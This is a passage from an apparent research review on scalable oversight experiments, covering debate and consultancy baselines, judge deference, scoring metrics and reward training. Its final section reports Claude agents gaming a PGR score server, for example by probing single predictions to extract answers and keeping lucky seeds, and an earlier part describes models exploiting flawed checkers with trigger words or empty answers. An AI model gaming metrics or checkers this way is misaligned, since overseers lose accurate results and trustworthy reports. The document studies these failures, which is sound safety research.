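The first analysis of the open consultancy data mistakenly used the weak judge's own answers, instead of the strong model's, to decide which side the consultant would have chosen. The team checked its code after Roger pointed out that the judges would have scored higher by trusting the consultant. The strong model's solo score is also worth reporting because it can expose errors like this.

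Other experimenters can copy this design by having a consultant argue for both answers to every question and having the strong model also answer each question directly. The same transcripts then give scores for both assigned and open consultancy, and the direct answers also give the score for the strong model alone. Experimenters should also report how often the judge accepts right and wrong answers, so that readers can work out what would happen with a better or worse strong model.

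### Two consultants who never reply to each other

Debate may beat a single consultant only because the judge hears both sides. In the QuALITY results given earlier from *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, hearing two separate cases accounted for most of debate's advantage. The same experiment also included ensembled consultancy, a baseline that shows how much of that effect comes from reading the two cases side by side.

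| Protocol | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One argument for an assigned answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | An argument for each answer, on separate occasions, with the two results averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both arguments together | 75% |
| Debate | Both arguments together, after each side has seen the other's opening | 77% |

Averaging helps because the judge gives a probability, not just a yes or no. The judge may find both arguments believable but be 90% confident in one and 60% in the other. Averaging accounts for 4 points of the 9-point gap between single consultancy and debate, and reading both arguments together accounts for another 3.

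The last 2 points can't be credited to the exchange alone. The consultants had trained to convince a judge who heard only them, and double consultancy used the same models. The debaters had trained against an opponent, so they may have learned to argue better even when neither side answers the other. To isolate the effect of replying, an experimenter would also have to test the trained debaters without letting them see each other's arguments.

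The judge, an unmodified GPT-4-Turbo, agreed with the consultant 72% of the time even before any consultant had been trained, so the researchers trained it on earlier human verdicts, partly to make consultancy a tougher baseline. They point out that the model judge in Khan and colleagues' experiments agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. A judge who always agrees scores exactly 50% in assigned consultancy, however good the arguments are. Some of debate's large advantage in those experiments may therefore have come from the judge's tendency to agree with consultants.

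Elasky and colleagues tried a different kind of double consultancy on code. Two consultants each wrote and defended their own program, and the judge assessed both. With the larger pair of Qwen models, the judge's macro-F1 score was 69.5 with one consultant and 71.7 with two, a difference that could easily be chance. With the smaller pair, the score fell from 69.4 with one consultant to 63.8 with two. Elasky and colleagues call these results preliminary.

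A second consultant helped on the stories but not on the code, probably because one of the two consultants on the stories always argued against the wrong answer. On the code, each consultant defended its own program, so the judge might never read an argument against a wrong one. An experimenter who reports using two consultants should say whether they had to disagree.

On the code and logic tasks, a single critique was a much harder baseline to beat. Elasky and colleagues showed the judge only the solution and the critic's opening statement. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge scored 84.6 this way and 83.3 after a full debate. In all three pairs where debate helped, the verdicts after one critique matched those after a full debate on 94% to 99% of questions. Someone who compared full debate only with consultancy would have credited the rebuttals with a gain that came from the first critique.

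### Assigned and chosen positions in 2026

Recent experiments still differ in whether they let models choose their positions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* assigns positions in both debate and consultancy. This guarantees that a model defends the false claim, but models trained to be truthful may defend it half-heartedly, or reword it until it means nearly the same as the true one. The researchers therefore required every argument to follow a general position on the topic. For example, a debater with a false claim about supersonic aircraft had to argue as if such aircraft had never existed.

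*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* uses a single model that defends its own answer, because that is what people usually encounter when they use a model. Elasky and colleagues chose open consultancy because the baseline can be artificially weak when a consultant must defend an answer it would never have given.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (July 2026) uses naturally occurring disagreements. Two strong models answer each question separately, and the experiment keeps the 620 cases in which they differ and exactly one is right. In debate, each model must keep defending its first answer. In disagreement resolution, the models look for the point where their arguments diverge, and either may adopt the other's answer. The table gives average accuracy over two pairs of strong models, two judges and three sets of questions.

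| Procedure | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two separate consultants | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always taking the stronger consultant's answer | 64.6% |

The paper's main claim is that disagreement resolution beats debate by 12.9 points. But debate is a weak baseline here, since it also loses to two consultants who never interact. Disagreement resolution beats those consultants by only 5.1 points, and for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 it scores 56.5% while the consultants score 59.3%.

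Debate's gain of about 30 points over the judge alone is also misleading. The judge alone had to choose among all the options in a multiple-choice question, while the debates pointed to two of them, one of which was always right. Picking one of those two answers at random would score 50%, slightly more than the judges achieved after reading the debates. A fairer baseline would show the judge the two disputed answers without any arguments.

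Always taking the stronger consultant's answer did better on average than any of the protocols. To do this, an overseer would have to know which model is stronger. That would have been possible here, because the same model in each pair did better on all three sets of questions.

The researchers also ran a version in which each consultant started out right about half the time, so favouring one of them would score only about 50%. Disagreement resolution scored above 50% in nine of the twelve conditions and beat debate in eleven, which is better evidence that the discussion itself helped. But when the consultants reached agreement, the judges adopted their answer at least 99.5% of the time, so the score mostly measures how well the consultants resolved their disagreement.

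Keeping only the disagreements also removes every question on which both strong models made the same mistake. Neither model would have had any reason to object on those questions, so a protocol that does well on disagreements may still give the judge no warning when the models share a mistake.

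## When the judge simply trusts the model

A judge who copies every answer from the strong model gets the same score as the model, but one who copies only when they don't know the answer can score higher without checking any of the model's answers. Suppose a judge faces 100 yes/no questions, knows the answers to 20 and guesses the other 80. Alone, the judge gets 20 + 40 = 60 right on average. The model gets 75% right, both on the questions the judge knows and on the rest. If the judge answers the 20 known questions and copies the model's answers to the other 80, the judge gets 20 + 60 = 80 right.

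The model was wrong on 20 of the 80 questions that the judge handed over, and the judge accepted all 20 wrong answers. The pair still beats the judge by 20 points and the model by 5, which could be mistaken for successful oversight.

If the judge knows a share *k* of the answers and the model is right on a share *m*, the pair scores *k* + (1 − *k*)*m*. Its advantage over the model alone is *k*(1 − *m*). With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same habit scores 96%, so the advantage falls from 5 points to 1. The advantage could disappear sooner than this formula implies, because the extra points come only from questions that the judge knows and the model gets wrong, and a better model will probably know most of what an ordinary person knows.

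### People with an unreliable assistant

This habit may explain part of the best-known positive result in the field, from the 2022 sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues. Participants chatted with a 52-billion-parameter language model. They could ask it anything and reset the conversation to see whether it gave the same answer again. Five people answered exam questions from MMLU, and five others answered QuALITY questions with five minutes for each, too little time to read the story. Each person answered 100 four-option questions with the model and then a different 100 alone.

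| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at step-by-step reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

These figures exclude one person from each group. Working alone, these two people scored 84% and 89%, which was already better than the model. Bowman and colleagues removed them because sandwiching requires participants who lack something the model can supply. They acknowledge that the exclusion makes it harder to see cases where the model's help is useless.

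A rough calculation shows how much selective deference could raise scores on MMLU. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest among four options would score about 57%, as these people did alone. If they kept their 43% and copied the model's direct answers on everything else, they would score 75.6%. Their actual score with the model was 75.4%. The close match is partly luck, since people often half-know an answer and the model may do worse on the questions they find hard. But it means that people could have reached the MMLU result without checking any of the model's answers.

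The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72%, almost 5 points below the actual score. The participants' notes suggest this is because they tested what the model told them by asking it for quotations and searching the story for them. On MMLU they had no text to search, and they learned to trust the model's facts but distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning.

Access to the model also made people more confident. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%. When the group's combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

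### Longer conversations and worse answers

*Confirmation bias* includes a new analysis of the transcripts from this experiment. On MMLU, people sent the model an average of 4.52 messages on questions they got right and 5.60 on questions they got wrong (p = 0.013). They did best when they sent no messages. In a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, the averages were 3.61 and 5.80. On QuALITY, the length of the conversation made no difference in either experiment.

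The researchers suggest that people answered the MMLU questions themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. This strategy could not have worked as well on QuALITY, where nobody knew the stories beforehand.

The pattern fits the researchers' explanation but doesn't establish it, because people probably talk longer about hard questions, and they would get more of those wrong even if they checked the model's claims carefully. The transcripts are evidence against the idea that long cross-examination made the MMLU teams successful. The researchers claim only that selective deference may explain some of the gain.

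### Judges with little knowledge of their own

The natural next test is to take away the judge's independent knowledge. For the first of two experiments in *Confirmation bias*, the researchers wrote or adapted 192 two-option questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban. They recruited 192 people online, who scored 55% alone, barely better than guessing. Each person then discussed four questions with GPT-3.5. The model's direct answer was right on three of the four, and the researchers warned people in the instructions that the model was usually but not always right.

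After these conversations, people were right 71% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone at 75% (p = 0.007). Someone who knew 10% of the answers, which is enough to explain the 55%, and copied the model's answers to the rest would have scored about 77%.

The overall score combines two different results. People answered correctly about 82% of the time when GPT-3.5's direct answer was right and 37.5% of the time when it was wrong. So for every 100 questions, they gave up about 13 of the model's right answers and corrected about 9 of its wrong ones.

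Some of those corrections had little to do with oversight. The researchers read all 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer even though the model's direct answer had been wrong. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 switched to the right answer during the conversation, so the person could have just followed it. Another 12 came from slips, outside help, prior knowledge or apparent luck. In the remaining 40, which are 21% of the 192 cases where the direct answer was wrong, people caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from what it told them.

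Catching contradictions may also stop working. A model that deceives consistently, or sincerely holds a consistent false belief, won't give itself away like this.

Half of the participants first read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. They scored 73% and the other half scored 69%, but the difference was not significant. Participants who read the arguments deferred less to the model. For someone who started with 50% confidence in the model's direct answer, the average shift would have raised that confidence to about 74% with the arguments and 83% without them.

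People who had read both arguments were also more accurate when the model's direct answer was wrong (p < 0.001). This resembles the finding by Kenton and colleagues that an opponent helps most when the strong model is mistaken. However, the researchers had not planned this accuracy comparison. They had planned to test whether the arguments helped people follow the model more when it was right than when it was wrong, and they found no significant effect.

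People who had read the arguments also gave probabilities that were further from the truth, on average, than those given by people who had not. This is what one would expect if the people who had not read them mostly deferred with confidence to a model that was right three times out of four.

### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

People in the chat experiment spent about seven minutes on each question and could not look anything up. The second experiment in *Confirmation bias* removed both limits. In it, 106 British freelancers worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question they gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, gave a new probability, spent about 20 minutes researching online and gave a final probability. GPT-4 was again right on 75% of the questions. Half of the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that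 they could research to test its answer.

The group with the lists scored 73% and the group without them 74%, so neither did better than copying GPT-4. The lists also made no significant difference on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. The lists may have failed because they weren't very good. For the 12 wrong answers, experts judged that only 39% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

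More worryingly, when GPT-4 was wrong, people on average became more confident in its answer after researching it. Their confidence rose less than when GPT-4 was right, so the research was of some use. Many treated a failure to find counter-evidence as support. One participant wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the wrong answer must be correct. Offering the last 39 participants a $15 bonus for each right answer did not remove the effect.

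Ten other people did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers, and they also averaged 73%. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 in the group that saw only GPT-4's answers. Anyone who copied GPT-4 throughout would score 75%, so the narrow spread in that group is another sign of deference. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, and two scored 58% and 50%. This small group was not part of the randomised comparison, so its results can only suggest that seeing the model's answer holds good researchers back as well as helping weak ones.

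### How the two biases get into an experiment

Psychologists distinguish two biases that could produce these results. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to information that contradicts it. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour information that supports what a person already believes.

Anything that makes the model look authoritative, such as its reputation or a confident label next to its answer, can cause automation bias in an experiment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that a person who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the model, which could defeat the purpose of having a person involved.

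Confirmation bias can affect any judge who has a view before seeing the evidence, whether the judge started with that view or got it from the model. The order in which the judge gets information therefore matters. Some MMLU participants in the 2022 experiment found it better to ask the model for facts and definitions before asking for its answer, so that a false answer would not influence them.

Hiding the model's answer may not stop judges from being swayed by it. For example, judges deciding whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it says it shares human goals can guess what it would say, and they may be inclined to believe it because it is so often right about other things. *Confirmation bias* calls this implicit consultancy. The paper suggests that experimenters imitate it by showing judges the model's usual answer first, then testing whether the oversight method can overcome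 that answer's influence.

Rahman and colleagues' experiment on COVID-19 claims shows how much an overall score can hide. Judges answered before and after each assigned consultancy, and their average accuracy fell only slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. The table divides the 448 sessions by whether the judge's first answer was correct and which answer the consultant defended.

| Judge's first answer | Consultant argued for | Sessions | Judge right afterwards |
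|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The right answer | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | The wrong answer | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | The right answer | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | The wrong answer | 90 | 18.9% |

Judges corrected 79 wrong answers and abandoned 85 right ones, so the changes nearly cancelled out. When the consultant disagreed with them, they changed their minds 75% of the time if the consultant was right and 51% of the time if it was wrong. They could therefore tell good arguments from bad ones to some extent, but a consultant arguing for a false claim still persuaded more than half of the judges who had started out right.

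The last row could reflect confirmation bias, since most of these judges kept their wrong answer when the consultant agreed with it. But they also heard no argument against that answer. Similarly, a judge who switches to a wrong answer may have deferred to the consultant, or may have examined the argument and found it convincing. The experimenter can't distinguish these explanations by comparing answers before and after, and so also needs to look at what the judge did to check the argument.

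Judges with mainstream views about the pandemic switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. Judges with sceptical views changed their minds in similar ways under the two protocols.

### When trust is well placed

Deferring to a source that knows more than you do is often sensible. A judge who knows only that the model is right 75% of the time does best by accepting every answer. On this view, experiments should reward selective deference as a skill, because the judge contributes what they know and leaves the rest to the model.

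*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) shows that combining a model's verdicts with people's can be more accurate than using either alone. The study tested ways to check the facts in 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. A model that searched the web gave the right verdict on 87.7% of them. People working alone were right 75.1% of the time, or 80.6% when several people voted on each sentence. To combine the two, the researchers ran the model 50 times on each sentence. They kept its verdict when more than 62% of the valid runs agreed, and otherwise used the people's vote. This combination was right 89.3% of the time.

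The combination worked because people were more accurate than the model where the model was unsure. People were right on 71.3% of the 280 sentences sent to them, while the model was right on 60.5%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new sentences.

People did better still when they saw the search results and quotations the model had found but not its verdict, which raised the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%. When Jain and colleagues also showed people the model's explanation, verdict and confidence, people relied on the model too much. As people gained practice, the benefit of showing only the evidence disappeared, and the more leading kinds of help began to make them less accurate.

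These results support trusting a model where someone has measured its reliability. They don't show that people can catch its mistakes elsewhere. The model alone decided the other 1,638 sentences, and its overall score implies that it got about 125 of them wrong. That may be acceptable for ordinary fact-checking. But a model that had learned to mislead its judges might repeat the same false verdict in all 50 runs, and the rule would then never send that sentence to a person.

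Whether deferring to the model counts as success depends on what the team is claiming. If the team only wants the most accurate answers from today's model, it succeeds when the judge and model together are more accurate than either alone. But to claim that people can oversee the model, it has to show that judges reject wrong answers they couldn't have corrected from their own knowledge.

### Designing for deference

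The experimenter should ask judges for an answer and a probability before they receive any help, again after they see the model's answer, and once more at the end. In the freelancers' experiment, the middle measurement let the experimenters see that the research itself had raised people's confidence in wrong answers. However, studies that Jain and colleagues review found that people rely less on a machine's advice if they have to decide for themselves first. To measure this effect, the experimenter can skip the early question for a random half of the judges.

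Screening judges for prior knowledge works best before the experiment, using separate questions and a cut-off chosen in advance. Bowman and colleagues removed their two high scorers only after seeing the results. Even a good screening test will miss some knowledge, so it also helps to report accuracy separately for questions that judges answered correctly and confidently before any help. In the opening example, setting aside the 20 known questions leaves 80 on which the pair scores 75%, the same as the model.

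Judges also need to know how often the model is wrong. Bowman and colleagues told people that asking the assistant for the answer would get less than three quarters right. Both experiments on law, medicine and Lojban used the phrase "most of the time", which could mean 60% or 95%, and each judge will interpret it differently. An exact figure removes this source of variation, although real overseers won't have one. To measure how much judges rely on the model's reputation, an experimenter could give different groups different figures for the same answers. If judges accept more wrong answers when they believe the model is more reliable, they are relying partly on its reputation and not only on the arguments.

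Splitting the results by whether the model was right, as Kenton and colleagues did, is informative only if the model makes enough mistakes. A model that is right 95% of the time makes only 10 mistakes on 200 questions, too few to estimate reliably how often judges catch them. The experimenter can add more questions that the model gets wrong, but must then tell judges the new error rate, or they will trust the model too much on this set.

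## How success is scored

The strong model's accuracy also affects what a judge's score means. Suppose a strong model attempts 100 problems and 80 of its solutions are correct. One judge accepts every solution without reading it. Another judge checks them, accepting 64 of the 80 correct solutions and rejecting 16 of the 20 wrong ones. Both judges assess 80 of the 100 solutions correctly.

| Score | Judge who accepts everything | Judge who checks |
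|---|---|---|
| Judge accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| False acceptance (wrong solutions that the judge accepts) | 20 of 20, or 100% | 4 of 20, or 20% |
| False rejection (correct solutions that the judge rejects) | 0 of 80, or 0% | 16 of 80, or 20% |
| Share of accepted solutions that are wrong | 20 of 100, or 20% | 4 of 68, or 6% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.74 |

Accuracy measures how often the judge is right on this particular set. It doesn't show whether the judge can tell a correct solution from a wrong one, because a judge can reach 80% on a set like this without examining the solutions.

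### Macro-F1

Macro-F1 corrects for this by scoring the judge separately on correct and wrong solutions and then averaging the two scores. The F1 score for correct solutions is

F1 = 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*),

where *a* is the number of correct solutions accepted, *b* the number of wrong solutions accepted and *c* the number of correct solutions rejected. For wrong solutions the formula is the same, except that *a* becomes the number of wrong solutions rejected.

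The judge who accepts everything has an F1 of 160/180 = 0.89 on correct solutions and 0 on wrong ones, which averages to 0.44. The judge who checks has an F1 of 128/148 = 0.86 on correct solutions and 32/52 = 0.62 on wrong ones, which averages to 0.74.

Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 over accuracy because the share of correct solutions differed between their pairs of models, and because a protocol can make a judge more inclined to agree, as consultancy in particular tends to do. Accuracy would have rewarded judges who gave the same verdict every time.

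Macro-F1 still depends on the share of correct solutions. A judge with 20% false acceptance and 20% false rejection scores 0.80 if half the solutions are correct, 0.74 if 80% are, and 0.58 if 95% are. The score for guessing by coin toss also varies. It is 0.50 on a balanced set and 0.45 on the set in the table.

The other weakness is that macro-F1 doesn't show which mistake the judge makes. Splitting it into separate F1 scores for correct and wrong solutions helps only partly, because F1 on wrong solutions also drops when the judge rejects correct ones. In the three pairs where debate helped, F1 on wrong solutions rose by 21 to 25 points and F1 on correct solutions by only 4 to 7. These gains don't necessarily mean that the judges mainly got better at catching wrong solutions. Opus 4.5, one of the three judges, had started out too strict, and the largest change in its verdicts was that it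 accepted more correct solutions. The rates of false acceptance and false rejection show each kind of mistake directly.

### Brier score

Some experiments ask the judge for the probability that a solution is correct instead of a verdict. The Brier score is the average squared difference between that probability and the truth, which is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A judge that gives 90% to a correct solution scores 0.1² = 0.01 on it, while giving 90% to a wrong solution scores 0.9² = 0.81. The Brier score measures how far we can rely on the judge's stated confidence.

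If the judge who accepts everything gives each solution a 99% chance of being correct, the Brier score is 0.8 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.99² = 0.196. If the same judge says 80% every time, the score improves to 0.16, even though the judge still hasn't read any solutions. The judge who checks can reach 0.12 by giving 94% to the solutions it accepts and 50% to those it rejects, since that is how often the solutions in each group are correct.

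Experimenters often compare a Brier score with 0.25, the score a judge gets by always saying 50%. On this set, 0.16 is the fairer baseline, because a judge can get it by always giving the strong model's overall success rate.

### When verdicts become rewards

Suppose a developer trains the strong model on these verdicts and gives it a reward of 1 for each accepted answer and 0 for each rejected one. On average, a correct answer then earns *t* and a wrong one earns *f*, where *t* and *f* are again the rates at which the judge accepts correct and wrong answers. Statisticians call the difference Youden's index:

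*J* = *t* − *f*.

The judge who checks has a *J* of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The judge who accepts everything has a *J* of 0, so right and wrong answers earn the same.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out how *J* affects a simplified model of training. The training method samples several answers to the same question and makes those with an above-average reward more likely. If the judge's mistakes are random and *J* is positive, wrong answers gradually disappear. If *J* is zero, training favours neither right nor wrong answers, and if *J* is negative, wrong answers take over. A *J* of 0.5 roughly doubles the training time compared with a perfect judge, but the model ends up equally good.

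On this theory, false acceptances are no worse than false rejections, because a rise of one percentage point in either rate lowers *J* by the same amount. False rejections can do more harm late in training, when most answers are correct. At that stage, the remaining error falls with the inverse square of training time if the judge never rejects a correct answer, but only with the inverse of training time if it sometimes does.

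Experiments with random mistakes don't clearly favour either view. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) includes ten pairs of training runs on programming tasks, with the two error rates swapped within each pair. The run with more false acceptances did worse in six pairs, better in three and the same in one. The differences were at most 0.026, on rewards of about 0.8 to 0.9. All the runs used the same random seed, and the paper warns against concluding from them that one kind of mistake is generally worse. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites a result from Rad and colleagues with *J* at 0.3. The trained model scored 14.6 when most mistakes were false acceptances, 16.0 when most were false rejections and 20.8 when there were no mistakes.

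The stronger reason to worry about false acceptances is that a judge's mistakes are usually not random. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and planted a different flaw in the checker each time:

- One checker rejected correct answers in a common mathematical format. The model stopped using the format and ended up about as accurate as with a perfect checker.
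- Another accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly". The model learned to begin with that word, and its accuracy levelled off too early, at 64.3%.
- A third accepted any answer that contained the word "python". The model learned to write something that looked like code and then make up the output. Its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a perfect checker.

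A model can get around a judge's systematic false rejections by answering differently, and it still has to be right to earn the reward, whereas systematic false acceptances let it earn the reward without being right. Egashira and colleagues also found that training can collapse even if the false acceptance rate is very low at the start, because the model produces whatever triggers the false acceptances more and more often. A low rate before training therefore doesn't show that a judge is safe to train against.

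This matters for oversight experiments because their judges are often language models. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) notes that model judges tend to accept wrong solutions, while rule-based checkers tend to reject correct ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, a model judge in that study accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. In another study they review, five of ten training runs against a model judge collapsed, mostly because the model being trained had learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted.

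False rejections still do damage, especially if they fall on the questions where the model most needs to learn. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that rejected 49% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of its problems and 0.6% on the easiest quarter. An average would hide this difference, so both error rates are worth reporting by difficulty.

### The case against judge accuracy

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that judge accuracy is the wrong way to score a protocol meant to make a model honest. They imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the judge trusts the model blindly. It gets high accuracy because today's models usually tell the truth. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on school mathematics questions, it chose the right one more than 90% of the time.

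A future model might behave differently, which would change the accuracy of any protocol that lets the model choose which answer to argue for. Assigned consultancy avoids this, but its score depends on how often the experimenter assigns the wrong answer. Comparing a protocol with the judge alone has the drawback that the protocol usually gives the judge more information, and there is no obvious way to adjust for how much.

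Their alternative is the agent score difference (ASD), which measures how much better off the strong model is if it argues for the truth. The experimenter runs the protocol twice on each question. In one run the strong model argues for the true answer, and *p*_true is the probability that the judge gives to this answer afterwards. In the other run the model argues for the false answer, and *p*_false is the probability that the judge gives to that one. If the model's reward is the logarithm of the judge's belief, then

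ASD = log *p*_true − log *p*_false.

A judge who believes the truthful model with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6 gives an ASD of log(0.8/0.6) = 0.29. The two probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations. In OpenTrust both are 1, so the ASD is 0, as it should be for a protocol that gives the model no reason to be honest.

The calculation doesn't use how often the model would choose to lie, so researchers don't have to guess it. They can also calculate the score for a judge who hears no argument. In that case, the model does better by giving whichever answer the judge already believes.

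In debates where both sides write at the same time, the judge reads the same transcript whichever debater we are scoring, so the two probabilities add up to 1. The ASD then contains the same information as the judge's belief in the true answer. Judge accuracy and ASD therefore mostly agree for this kind of debate, though they can differ for consultancy.

### Choosing between the two versions of ASD

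Because of the logarithm, two judges can get the same score even when one separates truth from lies by a much wider margin. Suppose another judge believes the truthful model with probability 0.08 and the lying one with probability 0.06. The ASD is log(0.08/0.06), which is again 0.29, although this judge's beliefs differ by only 2 percentage points and the first judge's differ by 20. The score can even be higher for the less useful judge. Beliefs of 1% and 0.1% give an ASD of 2.3, while beliefs of 99% and 11% give 2.2. If the judge ever gives a probability of zero, the score becomes infinite.

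Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use logarithms to explain the idea but recommend Brier scores in practice, because these are always finite. Their formula is

ASD = −[(*p*_true − 1)² + *p*_false²] + [*p*_true² + (*p*_false − 1)²].

The squares cancel when we multiply this out, which leaves

ASD = 2(*p*_true − *p*_false).

The Brier version gives 0.4 when *p*_true is 0.8 and *p*_false is 0.6, and 0.04 when they are 0.08 and 0.06. It ranges from −2 to 2. If the judge only accepts or rejects, the average of *p*_true is the rate at which the judge accepts true answers and the average of *p*_false is the false acceptance rate, so the Brier version is twice *J*.

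The experimenter should choose the version that matches the reward the developer plans to use. The logarithmic version fits a reward equal to the logarithm of the judge's belief. The difference *p*_true − *p*_false fits a reward equal to the belief itself, or a reward of 1 for each accepted answer. The experimenter should also publish both probabilities so that readers can calculate the other version.

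### A small test of ASD

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried out the score on 100 school mathematics questions from the GSM8K data set. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a plausible wrong answer to each. GPT-4o-mini was the only judge. The strong models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. The right-hand column of the table shows half the ASD, which, by the formula above, equals the average difference between the judge's two beliefs.

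| Protocol | ASD (Brier version) | Difference in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (four variants) | 1.37 to 1.42 | 68 to 71 points |
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 62 points |
| One argument, no questions from the judge | 1.23 | 61 points |
| Consultancy, with questions from the judge (four variants) | 0.28 to 0.37 | 14 to 18 points |

Debate performed best, but the improvement over the judge alone was modest. It corresponds to the judge's average belief in the true answer rising from about 81% to about 85%. More turns made no significant difference.

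The judge did much worse with consultancy than with no help. The researchers suggest that talking to the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. The result could also be due to different instructions, because the researchers told the consultants that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct, but didn't tell this to the models that wrote a single argument. To find out whether the conversation itself does harm, an experimenter would have to repeat the test with the same instructions in both protocols.

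The researchers also tested whether ASD rises as the strong model gets better at persuading the judge, which earlier experiments had studied using Elo ratings. ASD rose in debate and showed no significant trend in consultancy. The test used only one judge and five versions of the strong model, so it can only demonstrate the method, as the researchers acknowledge.

An average ASD can also hide questions on which the model scores higher by arguing for the false answer. Suppose *p*_true exceeds *p*_false by 50 points on 90 questions and falls short of it by 50 points on the other 10. The average difference is 40 points, the same as for a protocol with a 40-point advantage on every question, but long training could teach the model to argue for the false answer on those 10 questions. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose looking at the worst ASD as well as the average, because a very capable model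 might need to get only one dangerous action past oversight. It is also simple to report the share of questions on which the false answer scores higher.

### Performance gap recovered

Judge accuracy and ASD describe a judge's verdicts or beliefs. Performance gap recovered (PGR) describes the model that comes out of training. Experimenters use it when a small model supervises a large one, and calculate it from three scores on the same test:

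PGR = (*m* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*).

Here *w* is the weak supervisor's own accuracy, *m* is the strong model's accuracy after training under the weak supervisor, and *c* is its accuracy after training on the correct answers. If *w* is 60%, *m* is 75% and *c* is 90%, the method has closed 15 points of a 30-point gap, so the PGR is 0.5. The score measures how much of the strong model's ability a method brings out without access to correct answers.

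We can calculate a similar ratio for a judge, with the judge alone as the lower limit and the judge with full information as the upper limit. For the model judge in Khan and colleagues' hidden-text experiment, this gives 28/44.5 = 0.63.

PGR becomes unstable when the gap is small, because PGR divides by the gap. Suppose the weak supervisor scores 88%, the upper limit is 90%, and a method reaches 89%, giving a PGR of 0.5. If the method scored one percentage point higher or lower, its PGR would be 1 or 0. In the example with a 30-point gap, a percentage point changes the PGR by only about 0.03.

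The other two scores also contain errors. If all three have independent standard errors of size *s*, the standard error of the PGR is approximately

*s* / (*c* − *w*) × √(1 + PGR² + (1 − PGR)²).

An accuracy of 80% on 1,600 questions has a standard error of 1 percentage point. If each accuracy used to calculate the PGR has an error of that size and the PGR is 0.5, the standard error of the PGR is 0.04 for a 30-point gap and 0.61 for a 2-point gap. Even 0.61 understates the uncertainty, because the measured difference between *c* and *w* could easily be zero or negative when the gap is so small.

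The upper limit can also distort the score even when chance plays no part. If the experimenter trains the comparison model carelessly, so that it reaches 85% instead of 90%, the PGR in the first example rises from 0.5 to 0.6 even though the method is no better. Publishing *w*, *m* and *c* lets readers notice both problems and see whether a PGR of 0.5 means a gain of 15 points or 1.

### Claude agents that tried to raise PGR

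*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Anthropic in 2026, shows what can happen when someone optimises this score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to find training methods with a high PGR. The weak supervisor was a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the strong model was a newer Qwen model with four billion parameters. The researchers chose this pair partly because the gap between the two was large. The Qwen models' main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies is better.

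Each agent could propose ideas, run experiments and share results with the others. One of their methods kept only the half of the weak supervisor's labels that best matched how the strong model already grouped the examples. Two human researchers had spent seven days adjusting four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days and 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000.

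The researchers had removed the correct answers from the agents' workspaces, but the agents could send predictions to a server as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR. They found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- On a mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. It ignored the weak supervisor and used the most common answer.
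- On a programming task, agents ran the programs against tests to see which ones worked. They also worked out which model had written each program, and which models were more often right.
- Agents trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result.
- Agents changed a single prediction and checked whether the PGR went up or down, which revealed the correct answer to that question.

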